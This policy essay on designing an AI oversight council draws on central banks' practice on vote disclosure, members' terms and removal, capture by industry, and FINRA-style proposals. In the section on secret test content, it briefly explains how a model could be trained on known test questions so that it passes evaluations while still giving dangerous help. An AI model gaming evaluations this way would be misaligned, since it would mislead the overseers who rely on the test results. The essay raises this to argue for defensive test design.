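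### Named votes, vote counts and secret votes

Central banks have not settled on one way of publishing votes.

| Committee | Votes | Record of the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| FOMC | Names, on the same day | Minutes after three weeks, transcripts after five years |
| Bank of England | Names, on the same day | Minutes on the same day, transcripts of prepared statements after eight years |
| Reserve Bank of Australia | Count without names, on the same day | Minutes after two weeks |
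| ECB Governing Council | Not published | Summary after four weeks |

Named votes let outsiders hold each member to account and check over time whose judgement was good. The Bank of England has gone furthest. Since November 2025, its minutes have included a short statement from each member explaining their vote. The Fed names its voters but doesn't say who made each of the interest-rate projections that participants submit four times a year. Money and Banking, a blog about central banks, argued in August 2026 that the Fed should name them, because anonymity makes it impossible to see whose view of the economy has proved right.

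The case against publishing votes by name is strongest at the ECB. Angeloni (2020), in *Should votes in the ECB Governing Council be disclosed?*, points out that regional Fed presidents need the approval of the Board in Washington, but euro area countries choose their central bank governors alone. These governors cast most of the council's votes, and a governor whose vote was public could come under pressure to put national interests first. The finding about regional presidents after 1993 makes this a serious worry.

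Disagreement within the ECB's council has nevertheless become public. In 2019 the Dutch central bank published a statement of dissent on its website. Angeloni notes that the ECB's statute makes the proceedings confidential but does not clearly forbid the publication of individual positions, and suggests giving European institutions a say in appointing governors. The ECB published the council's summary of its discussion, *Meeting of 9-10 September 2026* (2026), on 8 October.

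Australia took a middle course in July 2025, when its central bank began publishing vote counts without members' names. The official review behind the reform, quoted in The Adviser, recommended vote counts because they show how close a decision was, but rejected names because they could stifle frank discussion and expose members to lobbying. According to MNI (2025), the board's first published vote was six to three for leaving rates unchanged, with the minority favouring a 25-basis-point cut. The Australian Treasury's *RBA Statement on the Conduct of Monetary Policy and Statement of Expectations* (2025) made unattributed votes part of the government's wider reform of the bank.

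A vote count published without names can still reveal how members voted. A unanimous count reveals everyone's vote, and if only one member has publicly called for a rate cut, readers will guess who cast the only vote for it. The count also shows how close the decision was. If an AI body voted five to four to release a model, the company could infer that a slightly more capable successor might not pass.

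The Fed may publish less. Kevin Warsh advised the Bank of England on its transcripts in 2014, and as Fed chair he set up a task force on communications in 2026. Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, is one of its three leaders (Federal Reserve, *Communications*, 2026). American Banker's *'We have a task force for that'* reported that the review would cover minutes, transcripts, projections and press conferences, with recommendations due by the end of the year. Brookings (2026) had surveyed academics and private analysts who follow the Fed, and nearly all wanted the chair to keep holding a press conference after every meeting.

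### What makes decisions predictable

A committee can publish a lot and still surprise people. MPA's *Why did the RBA decide against cutting interest rates?* reported that Australia's first published vote count came with a decision markets had not expected. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Board Meeting* (2025) note that the board had gone against confident market expectations before.

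A committee whose members express different views in public can be about as predictable as one whose members all say the same thing. *Communication by Central Bank Committee Members* (Ehrmann and Fratzscher, 2007) compares three committees. Members of the Fed's FOMC usually voted together but expressed individual views in speeches. Members of the Bank of England's committee voted more independently but spoke more alike, and the ECB's council appeared united in both votes and speeches. Markets predicted decisions about equally well at the Fed and the ECB, so Ehrmann and Fratzscher saw no single best approach.

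*How Should Central Banks Communicate?* (2005), a separate study of the Fed by the same researchers, found that markets predicted decisions less well when members' remarks about interest rates differed more. Both results can be true, because traders may learn over the years which speakers matter most but still find it harder to predict a decision when members openly disagree.

The committee's membership also helps predict its decisions. Economists often define an interest-rate surprise as the part of a change that the Fed's usual response to its staff forecasts doesn't explain. *The Systematic Origins of Monetary Policy Shocks* (Hack, Istrefi and Meier, 2024) showed that a measure of the balance between hawks and doves, combined with economic forecasts, predicts some of these surprises. When inflation threatens, for example, a hawkish committee may raise rates by more than the average committee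 would, and the difference counts as a surprise under a formula that ignores who the members are.

These are surprises relative to a formula, and traders who follow the members closely may already expect them. But the result shows that an outsider can predict a committee's decision by learning either the rule it follows or who its members are.

Central banks have a particular reason to be predictable, because expected future rates affect what people pay to borrow today. The Kent Clark Center's *The Fed's New Approach* says that in the 2010s, central banks lowered long-term rates by signaling that short-term rates would stay low. Fed chair Kevin Warsh rejects such guidance. Axios' *The Warsh Fed's new approach* (2026) reported that at his first meeting as chair, in June 2026, nine of 18 officials projected at least one rate rise that year, but Warsh submitted no projection and declined to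 say how likely a rise was. An analyst in Investment Executive's *Warsh's gamble* thought mortgage rates might end up a quarter of a percentage point higher as a result.

### What an AI body should make predictable

An AI body has no comparable reason to hint at its next decision. A hint that a model will probably pass would pressure members to ignore a bad test result that arrived later. But companies need to know what the body will judge and what will follow from its judgement.

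A council should publish its criteria before companies submit models. For example, it could say it will hold any model that helps untrained people complete a key step in making a biological weapon, unless tested safeguards block that help. A company could then check its model and fix any problem before asking for approval. If outsiders can predict decisions better from the members' names than from the criteria and the evidence, the criteria are probably too vague.

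The timetable should be public too. If the council promises a decision within 30 days of receiving complete evidence, nobody can infer anything from a three-week wait. The rules should also state the consequence of each finding, such as a hold of a fixed length or release to screened customers only, and who can overrule it. Otherwise members may soften a finding because they fear an extreme response, or overstate it because they expect officials to do nothing.

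The content of the tests should stay secret. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in response to 10 per cent of harmful requests, and a tester tries 50 that the company has never seen. The chance that the model refuses all 50 is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%.

If the company knows the 50 requests in advance, it can train the model to refuse only those. The model then passes every time but still gives dangerous help with about one in ten other harmful requests. The company might do this without meaning to cheat, by including the published questions in its training data.

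A company can't easily challenge the result of a secret test, because it can't see the questions. The council could publish the kinds of harm it tests for, a few examples and the scoring method, and let an independent expert check any disputed questions. It could also publish old questions once it has replaced them.

### Publishing in stages

The council doesn't have to publish everything at once. The times below are suggestions for a council of nine that decides on releases.

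| When | What the council publishes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The same day | The decision, any conditions and the vote count | A close vote encourages the company to lobby before its next case |
| Within two weeks | Reasons from the majority and the minority | Members spend time agreeing on wording, and details may help attackers |
| After one year | Each member's vote and written judgement | Outsiders can't hold individual members to account until then |
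| After three years | Transcripts of prepared statements | Members may write for future readers, and the free discussion stays hidden |
| Only when secrecy is no longer needed | A classified annex with test questions, ways around safeguards and trade secrets | The public has to trust the few people who can read it |

The council should publish its decision at a fixed hour, after stock markets close if the company is publicly traded. Otherwise anyone who learns of it early could profit. It should also keep the first announcement short, because a detailed account written in a hurry could reveal how to misuse a model that customers already have.

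The reasons are the part that other companies can learn from, and a long delay in publishing them would delay that learning. Two weeks gives the council time to remove dangerous details and the majority time to answer the minority. The council could publish the reasons without names at first, though a distinctive argument may reveal its author.

Withholding the names for a year would make it harder to punish or reward members while a case is still fresh. Members should still have an incentive to prepare, since FOMC members changed their behaviour even though readers would have to wait five years. This protection is limited because a company that returns with a new model every year will soon know how members voted on the last one. On an international body whose members depend on their governments for jobs, names might have to stay secret for longer.

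The Bank of England offers the best precedent for publishing transcripts. Hansen and colleagues describe how its members informally split their meetings, debating freely on the first day and reading prepared statements on the second. The Bank publishes transcripts only of the second day. An AI council could do the same, because evidence from the Fed suggests that an audience improves prepared statements but discourages open argument.

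If members make up their minds during the free discussion, transcripts that leave it out will contain polished arguments for the decision but not the real reasons for it. Publishing everything, however, might only move the argument to private conversations. Laurence Meyer, the former Fed governor, recalled that Greenspan used to visit governors one by one before meetings to explain which way he was leaning.

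No study shows whether publishing after three years is better than after five, since the Fed's experience only allows a comparison between a five-year delay and no expected publication. After three years, most technical details about a frontier model would probably be obsolete while members still had reputations to protect.

The classified annex is the easiest tier to abuse. A council with weak evidence could put it there and ask the public to trust its conclusion, and a company could label an embarrassing result a trade secret. An independent reviewer should confirm that the annex supports the published reasons and check every two years what the council can release. All nine members also need access to the annex, or most of them will have to vote on evidence they haven't seen, as happens on the EU's scientific panel.

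## Who appoints members, for how long, and who can remove them

Keeping members' names secret for a year shields them from outsiders, but the official who appoints them may still learn how they voted. If that official can also dismiss them or deny them another term, they have a reason to vote the way the official wants. Founders can reduce that pressure through term lengths, rules on reappointment and removal, and the number of people who share the power to appoint.

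### The case for long terms that members serve once

In *Robust Design Principles for Monetary Policy Committees*, Archer and Levin (2018) recommend staggered, non-renewable terms longer than the political cycle. They would allow removal only for malfeasance or grossly inadequate performance.

Staggered terms prevent a new government from replacing everyone at once. If terms are longer than the political cycle, the politicians who chose a member may leave office before the member does. A ban on reappointment stops members from earning another term by pleasing anyone and from building a power base over decades. The heads of many interest-rate committees serve seven to ten years. The chair of the Federal Reserve has a renewable four-year term and therefore depends more on the president.

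Archer and Levin also show that such rules can fail. In late 1992, Venezuela gave its central bank a board with staggered six-year terms and allowed dismissal only for grave malfeasance. A banking crisis began in January 1994, and the central bank lent the deposit insurance agency about 4 per cent of the country's annual output, expecting the government to refinance the loans. When the government indicated that the bank would have to cover the full cost, the bank's head and two other board members resigned. Their replacements were willing to carry out the government's policy, so the government never had to dismiss anyone.

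Legal protection for Fed governors did not stop Presidents Johnson and Nixon from putting heavy pressure on Fed chairs over interest rates in the 1960s and 1970s. The Fed had gained much of its independence in 1951 through an agreement with the Treasury, without any new law. Archer and Levin conclude that independence lasts only if the public supports the institution's work. They chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases can't show how often legal protection succeeds. But a new AI body will have little public support at first, so relying on terms of office alone would be unwise.

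### How many seats one president fills

If members always serve full terms and the terms end at regular intervals, the number of seats that one president fills is

seats = members × years in office / length of term.

The Fed's seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, one of which ends every two years, so a president fills two seats in four years. Because governors' terms end early in even-numbered years and presidents take office early in odd-numbered ones, a president would need about seven years to appoint four governors, a majority. Those four would still have only a third of the FOMC's 12 votes.

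Only two governors have ever served their full terms, according to *Reform the Federal Reserve’s Governance to Deliver Better Monetary Outcomes* (Katz and Miran, 2024). The table assumes that each governor has the same chance of leaving early every year, independently of the others. It counts each seat once, even if the president fills it twice.

| Yearly chance of leaving early | Average seats filled in four years | Chance of filling a majority in four years | Average seats filled in eight years |
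|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0% | 4 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 23% | 5.0 |
| 10% | 3.7 | 56% | 5.7 |
| 20% | 5.0 | 91% | 6.5 |

If governors had a 10 per cent chance of leaving each year, about 23 per cent would last 14 years, compared with about 4 per cent if the chance were 20 per cent. These figures aren't directly comparable with the historical record, because some governors only complete a predecessor's term, but the record suggests that the lower rows are more realistic than the first.

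Katz and Miran cite the legal scholar Peter Conti-Brown's argument that governors have an incentive to time their resignations so that a sympathetic president can choose the successor. If governors do this, long terms, which were meant to limit any one president's influence, give one party a way to keep a seat.

Archer and Levin also point out that staggered terms work only if members complete them. An AI body would probably have more trouble keeping members than the Fed does, because AI companies can offer its technical experts very high salaries. If most members would leave a 14-year term early, a six-year term that most would complete would protect the body better.

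### The case for shorter terms and easier removal

Katz and Miran think that the Fed's protections have made it less accountable without keeping politics out. Miran later became a Fed governor. Their report points out that two Fed officials resigned in 2021 after scandals over personal trading, but that nobody in the leadership lost their job over the policy errors that contributed to inflation in the following years.

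One proposal for the US Federal Reserve would give its governors and regional presidents single eight-year terms and let the US president dismiss any of them at will. Fed governors would have to wait four years after leaving before taking a job in the executive branch, so that they have less reason to court the White House while in office. All 12 regional presidents would vote at every meeting, to balance the US president's greater power over the Fed governors. State governors would choose the boards that select the regional presidents.

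A new president would probably name all seven governors early. Katz and Miran expect the regional presidents to split about evenly between the parties, which would give the president's party around 13 of the 19 votes. The other party's appointees would need 10 of the 12 regional seats to outvote the president's party.

This plan is weak because the president could also dismiss the regional presidents. The regional boards would choose their successors, but the Board of Governors would have to approve them. A president who controlled the Board could therefore remove a regional president and have the Board reject one replacement after another, so the regional banks would limit the president's power only as long as the president chose not to use it fully.

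Katz and Miran also argued that their plan would be safer than existing law, because the Supreme Court might allow a president to dismiss the whole Board. That was a reasonable worry in 2024, but the Court's 2026 decision on Lisa Cook has made such a ruling less likely.

Their complaint that members who can't lose their jobs may keep making the same mistake is harder to answer. But dismissing people for bad results works only if you can tell from the results who is competent, and a few decisions are rarely enough. Suppose one member judges 80 per cent of models correctly and another 60 per cent. After ten models, there is about a 22 per cent chance that the worse member will have done at least as well as the better one. The comparison also requires someone to find out eventually which models were dangerous.

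Archer and Levin would instead have elected officials approve the committee's goals and main methods about every five years, outside reviewers examine its procedures, and members explain their own views at public hearings. Applied to AI, this would let elected officials decide how much risk is acceptable, but not whether a particular company may release a particular model. AI changes too quickly for a five-year cycle, so officials might have to review the goals every year or two.

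### How members' votes change over time

The length of a term also affects how members vote. Hansen and McMahon found that the Bank of England's outside members began to shift towards lower rates after about a year.

*First Impressions Matter* (2016) explains this kind of change by signalling. New members want the public to believe that they will keep inflation low, because people who expect low inflation ask for smaller pay rises. New members therefore vote for somewhat higher interest rates than they would otherwise prefer. Once they have a reputation for toughness, they can vote closer to their own preferences. In this model, every member becomes less tough over time, and those who care more about output change the most. The Bank's voting record fits both predictions.

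However, the committee has had few members, and other explanations are possible. For example, newcomers may follow their colleagues until they feel confident enough to disagree. The evidence for a change over time is therefore stronger than the evidence for its cause.

Members of an AI body might also start out strict, to convince companies that they are willing to hold back a model, or lenient, to show that they aren't hostile to the industry. Either way, short terms increase the share of members who are still establishing a reputation. The EU's scientific panel has two-year terms and the UN panel has three-year terms. The table shows how different term lengths would affect a nine-member council if one official appointed everyone and all members served full terms.

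| Length of term | When terms end | Average number of members in their first year | Seats filled by one official in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Four or five every year | 4.5 | All nine |
| 3 years | Three every year | 3 | All nine |
| 6 years | Three every two years | 1.5 | Six |
| 9 years | One every year | 1 | Four |

Two-year terms are especially awkward if they are renewable. Members would spend their first year establishing a reputation and their second hoping for reappointment, so they might never vote entirely as they thought best. A three-year term would leave perhaps one year free of both concerns.

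Short terms have advantages for an AI body. Knowledge of how to test models goes out of date quickly, and experts may agree to serve for two years but not for nine. If newcomers are stricter, frequent turnover also keeps the body stricter on average. Hansen and McMahon thought signalling improved the Bank's decisions and saw this as a reason for regular turnover. Founders who want short terms can avoid the pressure of reappointment by making the terms non-renewable.

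### Two Supreme Court decisions on removal

On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court decided two cases about the president's power to dismiss members of independent bodies. One of them, *Trump v. Slaughter*, concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Its five commissioners had seven-year terms, and the law allowed the president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025, President Trump fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

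The justices ruled six to three that the law's limits on removal were unconstitutional. They reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must be able to dismiss anyone exercising it. The FTC exercises that power because it makes binding rules, enforces them in its own proceedings and sues companies in court. The ruling overturned what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners.

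The majority argued, much as critics of technocratic bodies do, that voters don't know whom to blame for bad decisions when power is spread among officials the president can't dismiss. It added that agencies free from presidential control often become more dependent on Congress instead of truly independent.

The ruling lets presidents fire the heads of independent agencies at will, except at the Federal Reserve, Fortune (2026) reported. Members of at least eight such agencies had challenged their removal in court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*.

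The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) dealt with that exception. In August 2025, Trump tried to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook over allegations of mortgage fraud, which Cook denies. No president had previously tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111-year history. A lower court ordered that Cook stay in office during the lawsuit, and the Supreme Court voted five to four not to suspend that order.

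The majority decided the case on a narrow point of procedure. Before removing a governor, the president must explain the evidence and provide a way and a deadline to respond, which Trump had not done. The majority also said that "cause" requires a substantial reason, which depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and whether it relates to the governor's work. Otherwise a president could use any past mistake as a pretext, and governors would have that in mind when they voted.

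The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case means* (2026) notes that the president could try again to remove Cook. The Court has not decided whether the fraud allegation, if true, would be sufficient cause. But the protection has had a practical effect, because Cook has remained on the committee and voted against its decision in October 2026.

### What the rulings mean for a US AI commission

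Congress could not safely assume that an AI commission would get the same protection from removal as the Fed. The justices treated the Fed as a special case because it follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which the founding generation deliberately kept out of the president's control. AI regulation has no such history. A commission that made binding rules for developers, penalised them or took them to court would look much more like the FTC.

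Such a commission could still have staggered terms, but they would no longer limit how many seats a president could change. A president who objected to a decision to hold a model could dismiss the majority the next day. Limits on party membership would not help much either. A rule that no more than three of five members may belong to one party doesn't stop a president from dismissing the other two and leaving their seats empty.

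The Court's majority noted, however, that not every office created by Congress exercises executive power, and cited an earlier case suggesting that "investigative and informative" powers may only help Congress make laws. A body that tested models and reported its findings to Congress might therefore be able to keep protected terms. A body that advised the commerce secretary would have a weaker claim.

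Congress already has a similar body, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. The president can't remove its head, who serves a single 15-year term. An AI office of this kind could publish a finding that a model was dangerous but could not order a company to withhold it.

A limited role would also let more people appoint members. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that Federal Election Commission members chosen by congressional leaders could not enforce election law. That restriction doesn't apply to a body that only investigates and reports, so Congress could let leaders of both parties choose some of its members.

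Congress therefore has to choose between giving a single body power and protecting its members from removal, but it could create two bodies instead. A panel protected from removal would judge how dangerous a model was, and an official whom the president could dismiss would decide whether to block its release. The law would require the panel to publish its main finding at once and the official to explain any decision that departed from it. The president could still get a model released against the panel's warning, but the public would know about the warning.

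### The regulators in three US bills

None of the three main proposals in Congress appears to follow this plan. The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would all set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). They differ in who tests the models and what companies may do without permission.

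| Proposal | Who tests models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval that an advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Set safety standards, block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow |

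FRONTIER grew out of a longer discussion draft published in June 2026. According to a summary from Representative Trahan's office, the draft would have placed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department under a single director appointed by the commerce secretary. The director would have answered to the secretary, whom the president can dismiss at any time.

SAFE AI lets the commerce secretary block a release, while the center could limit the growth of capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "strong government oversight and due process" and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model. Neither this announcement nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions a commission or protection from removal in any of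 the bills.

After *Slaughter*, little is lost by leaving out protection from dismissal, because the courts would probably strike it down for a regulator with these powers. A single head can also act faster than a commission in an emergency. But a commission would still have some value even if the president could dismiss its members. Members could publish dissents, and a president who wanted a different decision would have to dismiss several people publicly rather than pressure one person privately.

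A vacancy would have opposite effects under different bills. MONITOR, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December 2026 in a press release carried by Targeted News Service, requires approval before a company releases a model. If nobody had the authority to approve models, companies would have to wait and would press the government to fill the post. Under a bill that lets a company release a model unless the government objects, a vacancy would let the company go ahead, and the people with most to lose might not notice. The law should therefore name a deputy who takes over at once with full powers.

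State laws offer another safeguard, because a state could continue to enforce its own rules if a president dismissed the federal regulator or told it to do nothing. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. The June draft would have overridden many state laws, which led Charlie Bullock to judge it harmful on balance in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026).

### Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's committee

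The Supreme Court's rulings don't apply to companies' own oversight bodies, so companies can give these bodies any mix of power and protection. In *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), Jonas Schuett and colleagues list five choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal form, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and its resources.

The table applies that list to two existing bodies and adds rows for terms and removal. The entries for Anthropic come from its 2023 description of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Those for OpenAI come from its 2024 announcement about its Safety and Security Committee and the commitments it made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025.

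| Question | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Electing some of the company's directors, eventually a majority | Overseeing safety and security, including major releases |
| Legal form | A trust that holds a special class of shares | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company |
| Who appoints | The trustees, although Anthropic's board chose the first ones | The foundation's board |
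| Term | One year | None announced |
| Who can end a member's service | The other trustees, by not re-electing the member | The foundation's board |
| Power to bind management | Only through the directors it elects | Can require safeguards or halt a release |
| Access to information | Notice of actions that could significantly change the company | Briefings from management on safety tests |

Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, and its managers don't choose new trustees, so they are more independent than most company boards. But because their terms last only one year, a trustee who often disagreed with the others could soon lose the seat. Trustees who choose their own colleagues may also gradually come to think alike. A single term of four or five years would reduce the first problem, and having an outside body nominate one or two trustees would reduce the second.

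If the trustees disagreed with a release, they would have to replace directors, who would then have to overrule or replace the managers. By then the model might have been available for months. The trust is therefore better suited to changing the company's general direction than to stopping a particular mistake.

Under the 2023 rules, a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. This became more important when Anthropic's shares began trading publicly in November 2026. If the rule survived the listing unchanged, the trust's security depends on who holds the voting shares and how the company counts votes. For example, if the threshold were 75 per cent and holders of 60 per cent of the votes took part, holders of 45 per cent of all votes could weaken the trust if the company counted only votes cast, but even a unanimous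 result would fall short if it counted all votes.

OpenAI's committee is much more powerful, because it can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. But its members' positions are less secure, because the foundation's board, on which they sit, decides who serves on the committee. In October 2025 that board included OpenAI's chief executive, and all its members except the committee's chair also sat on the company's board. The agreement with the attorneys general bars the chair from doing so.

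The committee would be more independent if the foundation gave its members fixed terms, allowed removal only for listed reasons, and required that a majority of them, not just the chair, have no seat on the company's board. Members without a board seat would have less reason to worry about how a delay would affect the company's revenue. They would also know less about its plans, so they would need their own staff and the right to see test results directly.

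### Terms for a council of nine

Single six-year terms would suit a nine-member council that reviews frontier models, with three terms ending every two years. Most members would have enough time to learn the job and then vote without seeking reappointment, while new experts would still join regularly. If three different appointers each filled one of the three seats that open every two years, none of them could have more than three appointees on the council at once, however long they stayed in office. In the United States, the appointers could be the president, congressional leaders and the National Academies, although a council chosen this way could probably only give advice.

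This arrangement works only if the appointers are independent of each other. A president whose party also controlled Congress might influence six of the nine seats. To reduce that risk, the two parties' leaders in Congress could take turns choosing members. If an appointer left a seat empty for more than 60 days, the other two appointers should be able to fill it together.

The council should not remove its own members by a simple majority, because five members who agreed could then expel the other four. It would be safer to let a panel of retired judges decide, and only on grounds such as a hidden conflict of interest, a serious leak or repeated absence. The member should see the evidence and have time to reply, as the Supreme Court required for Cook. Voting against the majority, or being wrong about a model, should never be enough to remove someone.

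The first nine members can't all serve six years, because their terms would end together. They could draw lots for terms of two, four and six years. Anyone who replaced a member mid-term should serve only the rest of that term, to keep the terms staggered. The council could make one exception to the ban on reappointment, for members who had served two years or less, because few good candidates would otherwise accept the shortest terms.

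## Keeping the companies under oversight from steering the body

Regulated companies, like politicians, have a reason to influence who sits on an oversight body. Until 2010, American bankers helped choose officials who supervised their own banks. Each of the Federal Reserve's twelve regional banks has nine directors. The commercial banks that belong to the system elect three Class A directors to represent them and three Class B directors to represent the public. The Board of Governors appoints three Class C directors, also to represent the public. All nine used to vote on the choice of the regional bank's president, whose staff inspect banks in the district.

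The financial crisis made that arrangement hard to defend. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, was a director of the New York Fed when it lent money to help JPMorgan take over the failing investment bank Bear Stearns in March 2008. The New York Fed's chairman, Stephen Friedman, was also a director of Goldman Sachs, which came under Fed supervision that September. Friedman bought more Goldman shares in December 2008 and resigned from the New York Fed in May 2009, after the purchase became public.

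In July 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US banking reform after the crisis, took the vote on presidents away from Class A directors. Class B and C directors with no affiliation to a firm that the Fed supervises now choose the president, subject to the Board's approval. Bankers kept their seats, so the regional banks still benefit from their knowledge of local lending. Bankers also kept some indirect influence over the choice, because banks elect the Class B directors, who are half of those who choose the president.

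### Five routes of capture

The 2010 rule deals with the most visible way companies can steer a body, which is by helping to choose its members. Companies can also steer it in other ways, and membership rules can't block all of them.

| Route | How it could work in AI | Can membership rules block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | Company employees sit on the body or help to choose its members | Yes |
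| Funding | Companies pay for the body or its testers and can threaten to stop | Only where the money goes to a member personally |
| Future jobs | A member hopes to work for a laboratory | Partly, with a waiting period |
| Information and access | A company decides which models and test results the body sees | No |
| Shared outlook | Members with similar careers overlook the same dangers | Partly, with a mix of backgrounds |

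Membership rules work best against influence that runs through a particular person, because someone can check a member's employer, shares and past jobs. They don't stop a company from withholding evidence. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out that companies now grant evaluators access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. Nine members with no ties to any AI company could still approve a dangerous model if they saw only the test results its developer chose to share.

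Company influence is hardest to detect when it comes from a shared outlook, because nobody has to act in bad faith. It can begin before a body exists, when someone decides which risks the body will cover. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem by proposing a special regulator for frontier AI.

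### Financial ties and votes on new drugs

The best direct evidence that members with financial ties to companies vote differently comes from the expert committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on medicines. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) studied 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 members on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She compared members who had no financial interests at stake with those who had interests in the company whose drug was under review, and with those who had interests in both that company and its competitors.

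The study reports odds, meaning the chance of a vote for the company divided by the chance of a vote against it. The last column of the table converts these odds into percentages for a question on which a member without ties would be equally likely to vote either way.

| Member's ties | Odds of voting for the company, compared with no ties | Chance of voting for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
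| The company and its competitors | 1.16 | 54% |
| Only the company | 1.49 | 60% |
| A seat on an advisory board, only for the company | 4.97 | 83% |

The 1.16 could easily be due to chance, but the two larger figures are statistically significant. If three members of a nine-member council sat on the company's advisory boards, and the other six were equally likely to vote either way, the chance of a majority for the company would rise from 50 to about 77 per cent.

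These figures don't show that money changed anyone's mind, since a company may hire advisers who already think well of its drug. The distinction matters less in designing a committee, because either way the company gets more favourable votes if its advisers have seats.

Lurie and colleagues (2006) examined FDA drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found that excluding members with conflicts of interest would have made the votes less favourable to the drugs under review, but would not have reversed any majority. On a council of nine that often split five to four, a single biased vote could change the decision.

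Pham-Kanter's result for members with ties to several companies comes from votes on particular companies' products, so it can't show how such members would vote on rules for the whole industry. Someone who consults for every leading laboratory may have no reason to favour one over another, but if the council votes on stricter tests for all laboratories, that person's clients all have the same interest in the outcome.

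### Who pays the inspector

Much of an AI body's evidence will come from outside testers and auditors, who may depend on the companies even if the body's members don't. An experiment in Gujarat, India, measured how much such dependence can matter. Factories there had to commission yearly pollution audits, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants for two years. They picked 233 plants at random for a new system, and the rest kept the old one. The new system assigned auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements to check them. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

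Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot in smoke, when 59 per cent actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

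The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't separate the effect of random assignment and central payment from that of the repeat measurements. AI auditing also has no standard as clear as a legal limit on smoke. A second team can rerun a test on the same version of a model but may disagree with the first about what the result means. That probably makes biased AI audits harder to catch than biased pollution audits in Gujarat, which is a reason to take more care over who chooses the auditor.

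### Proposals for an industry-funded regulator

In 2026 several people proposed that the AI industry fund its own regulator, supervised by the government. Their model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that every US securities broker dealing with the public must join. FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

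In April, *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) suggested such a body for perhaps a dozen frontier developers. Google took up the idea in June in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which describes a "frontier AI regulatory organization" with both independent directors and industry representatives on its board. Until the organization had its own standards, developers would hire auditors to check once a year whether the developers had followed their own published safety frameworks.

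Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a similar plan on 14 July. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a board that would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would provide most of the funding. Companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

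The idea quickly found support. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, lists Microsoft's chief executive among its backers and notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called the proposal thoughtful. But Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency that could block releases from the first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). The companies' approval shows that they could accept the plan, but gives little indication of whether the regulator would be strict.

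The same week, Bloomberg reported that the White House chief of staff was reviewing a proposal, developed with help from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, for a body of this kind under the SEC. Officials later circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for the leading developers. The draft went no further at the time, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

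### The case for the FINRA model

Speed is one of three practical arguments that supporters make. FINRA can put a minor rule change into effect as soon as it publishes the change, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major revision often takes a few months. Thomas argues that no legislature can match this, and that AI changes far faster than the law does.

High pay can also help limit the companies' influence. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts the going rate for good AI engineers at roughly $1 million a year and notes that Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. A private body with industry funding could pay that much. Engineers who expect to earn nearly as much at the regulator as at a laboratory also have less reason to please a future employer.

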